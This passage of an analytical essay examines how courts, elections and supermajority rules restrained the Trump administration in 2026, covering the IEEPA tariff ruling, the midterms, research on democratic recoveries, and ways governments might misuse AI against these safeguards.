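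Since January 2025, the US Supreme Court has let Trump dismiss commissioners, go ahead with layoffs and use Social Security records, but it ruled against his main economic policy, tariffs on most of the country's trading partners. He had imposed them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency. Five importers and 12 state attorneys general sued in April 2025, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Overturns “Reciprocal” and “Trafficking” Tariffs Imposed Under IEEPA* (2026).

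On 20 February 2026 the Court held by six votes to three that the power to regulate imports under IEEPA does not include the power to tax them. Two of the three justices Trump had appointed voted against him. Mondaq's *The U.S. Supreme Court Rejects IEEPA Tariffs* explains that the majority relied on the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to tax, and on the law's history, since no president had used it to impose tariffs in half a century. The dissenters considered tariffs a traditional way to regulate imports.

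The government stopped collecting these tariffs four days after the Supreme Court's decision, almost nine months after a trade court first ruled them unlawful. On the day of the decision, Trump kept a smaller version of the policy by imposing a new 10 percent tariff under another law, which caps such tariffs at 15 percent and 150 days unless Congress extends them.

Returning the money has been slower. By August the government had processed nearly $100 billion in refunds, according to Open Magazine's *Why is the US Refunding $100 Billion in Trump Tariffs?*. In November, with $166 billion at stake, importers were still asking a court to order automatic refunds for everyone eligible, while the administration tried to limit them (Rogelberg 2026, *Despite Trump administration’s efforts to limit tariff refunds*).

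Trump's party controlled both chambers of Congress and could have restored the tariffs with an ordinary law, but it did not. Members who were willing to ignore a tax imposed by the president would have had to vote for it themselves, nine months before an election. A ruling that makes a policy depend on a legislative vote can therefore restrain an executive even when the legislature has stopped doing so. Importers were also willing to sue because they stood to recover billions.

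### The midterms of November 2026

Trump tried to change how the states would run the midterms. Talking Points Memo's *Judge Blocks Key Portions of Trump’s Attempt to Take Over Mail-In Voting* reports that, in about half the states, a judge blocked the core of his March 2026 order, which called for a federal list of citizens. In September the Supreme Court rejected his attempt to use the Postal Service to limit postal voting, according to The Korea Times' *US Election Day arrives after surge in early voting* (2026). A judge in San Francisco ordered the Justice Department to stop threatening to prosecute election officials who did not act on its claims about noncitizen voters (The News International's *Judge bars DOJ and DHS from pressuring States over voter rolls*).

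Voting day, 3 November, was fairly ordinary. The Justice Department planned to send about 1,000 monitors, and New Mexico complained that some had questioned voters, but the troops and immigration agents officials had feared did not come. When a scanner fault delayed counting in a competitive New York district, the Republican candidate told voters every ballot would count. NPR's *Tens of millions cast ballots for midterms despite worries of Trump's interference* (2026) reports that Trump said that night he was "absolutely willing" to accept the results.

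Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats, the most they have won at an election since 1990, and will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats (The Korea Times, *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats*, 2026). Three House races remained open on 2 December. One was a Minnesota recount in which the Republican incumbent trailed by 324 votes (Skinner, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, 2026).

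Before the midterm election, Utah's lieutenant governor, Deidre Henderson, a Republican, refused to give the Justice Department the full voter roll, and the department sued her and lost. After the election, several Utah Republicans asked her to postpone certification and investigate matters including the ballot paper. She replied that the law gave the state board one job, computing the result, and the board certified it unanimously (KSL's *Utah board votes unanimously to certify the midterm election results*). Officials with such a narrow duty have little discretion for anyone to exploit.

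Huseman (2026) points out in *Election officials prepared for the worst. Trump’s midterm threats never fully materialized* that decisive margins left little to challenge, and that officials don't know whether their preparations deterred anyone. Someone would have had to reverse 42 results to deny Democrats a House majority. If Democrats had won 219 seats, reversing two would have been enough. The midterms are therefore good evidence that states could run a national election under federal pressure, but we can infer little from them about what would happen after a close one.

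Many voters on the losing side accepted how the 2026 midterms were run. In the Pew Research Center survey *Broad Satisfaction With 2026 Midterm Election Administration* (2026), 63 percent of people who voted for Republican House candidates said officials across the country had run the election at least somewhat well, but only 44 percent were confident about the counting of postal ballots.

From January the new Congress can investigate the administration, refuse it money and, in the Senate, reject its nominees. But overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so Democrats, in much the same position as Tusk, can't repeal what Trump signed without his consent or many Republican votes.

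### How recoveries usually end

A U-turn is a period of autocratization followed closely by renewed democratization. In *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?*, Scheppele cites two seemingly contradictory studies of how U-turns end. In the first, nearly 70 percent of 102 U-turns between 1900 and 2023 ended in democracy, and 33 of 39 democracies that had broken down completely became democracies again. In the second, which covers the past thirty years, 90 percent of the democracies that recovered from capture began another decline within five years.

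Both findings can be true because the first study records whether a country was a democracy at the end of its U-turn, while the second follows it for another five years. A new decline also doesn't necessarily end democracy. Suppose a country's electoral index falls from 0.80 to 0.45 and then recovers to 0.75, which counts as a success. If the index then slips to 0.63, it has passed V-Dem's threshold for a new episode, and the second study would presumably count a relapse, but the country may still be a democracy.

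The United States could fit both descriptions. Its score recovered after Trump's first term and began to fall again in 2024.

The periods also differ. The older cases probably include countries where democracy returned in 1945 because a foreign occupation ended and the occupier's officials left. Orbán's appointees kept their posts, and his party is still in parliament. But the second figure must rest on far fewer countries, because only 45 of the 102 U-turns since 1900 began in democracies, so a few different outcomes would change it noticeably. It supports the view that relapse is common, but not a forecast that Hungary has a one-in-ten chance.

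### Whether AI would weaken these safeguards

A government could use AI to guess how people vote from their posts, purchases and neighbourhoods, and threaten the jobs of likely opponents. The guesses would often be wrong, and the government couldn't check them because ballots are secret. The secret ballot should therefore still protect voters, as long as they believe it is secret. If they come to think that software can reveal their votes, some will vote the way the government wants out of fear.

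Better software could also help a party draw safer districts. In the example above, the party could have put 62 percent of the vote in seven districts and 22 percent in three. It would have started with seven seats instead of eight, but after the same swing it would have kept all seven with 42 percent of the national vote. Ordinary mapping software can already draw such a map. The plan works only if past votes predict where the next swing will come, and in Hungary the main challenger in 2026 was not a political force at the previous election. Poland requires proportional elections, so parties there have much less to gain from how districts are drawn.

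Of these safeguards, AI would weaken supermajority requirements least. Poland's Law and Justice party was 72 votes short of amending the constitution, and AI could not have supplied those votes unless it helped the party pressure members of parliament in large numbers. A government only three votes short, as Mexico's was in 2024, might find it very useful to have AI search private records for ways to pressure a few legislators.

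State-run elections are more exposed, because AI can be used to create work for local officials. A federal agency or a campaign group could use AI to write 10,000 challenges to a county's registered voters, each with its own plausible reasons. If a clerk needed 15 minutes to answer each one, answering them all would take 2,500 hours, well over a year's work for one person. The states keep their advantage if they retain the ballots and the final decision, and if courts let them set aside bulk challenges. Trey Grayson, a Republican who used to run Kentucky's elections, said after the midterms that the feared problems with AI and hacking did not appear to have happened (HeadTopics' *Trump says he’ll accept the results*).

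In Brazil, fake recordings of officials admitting fraud could persuade people to reject a correct count. The printed totals are a good defense if observers collect them before anyone can alter them and enough people trust whoever adds them up.

Courts depend on the executive being able, as well as willing, to undo what it has done. National Law Review's *U.S. Supreme Court Invalidates IEEPA Tariffs; Temporary Section 122 Surcharge Now Applies* (2026) reports that the trade court's refund orders were still on hold in May, pending customs agency software to process the refunds automatically. The agency had collected the money without difficulty. As governments automate more decisions, officials will more often tell judges that a system can't yet reverse them, and judges will seldom be able to tell whether this is true. Legislators could require agencies to show that they can undo automated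 decisions before they start making them.
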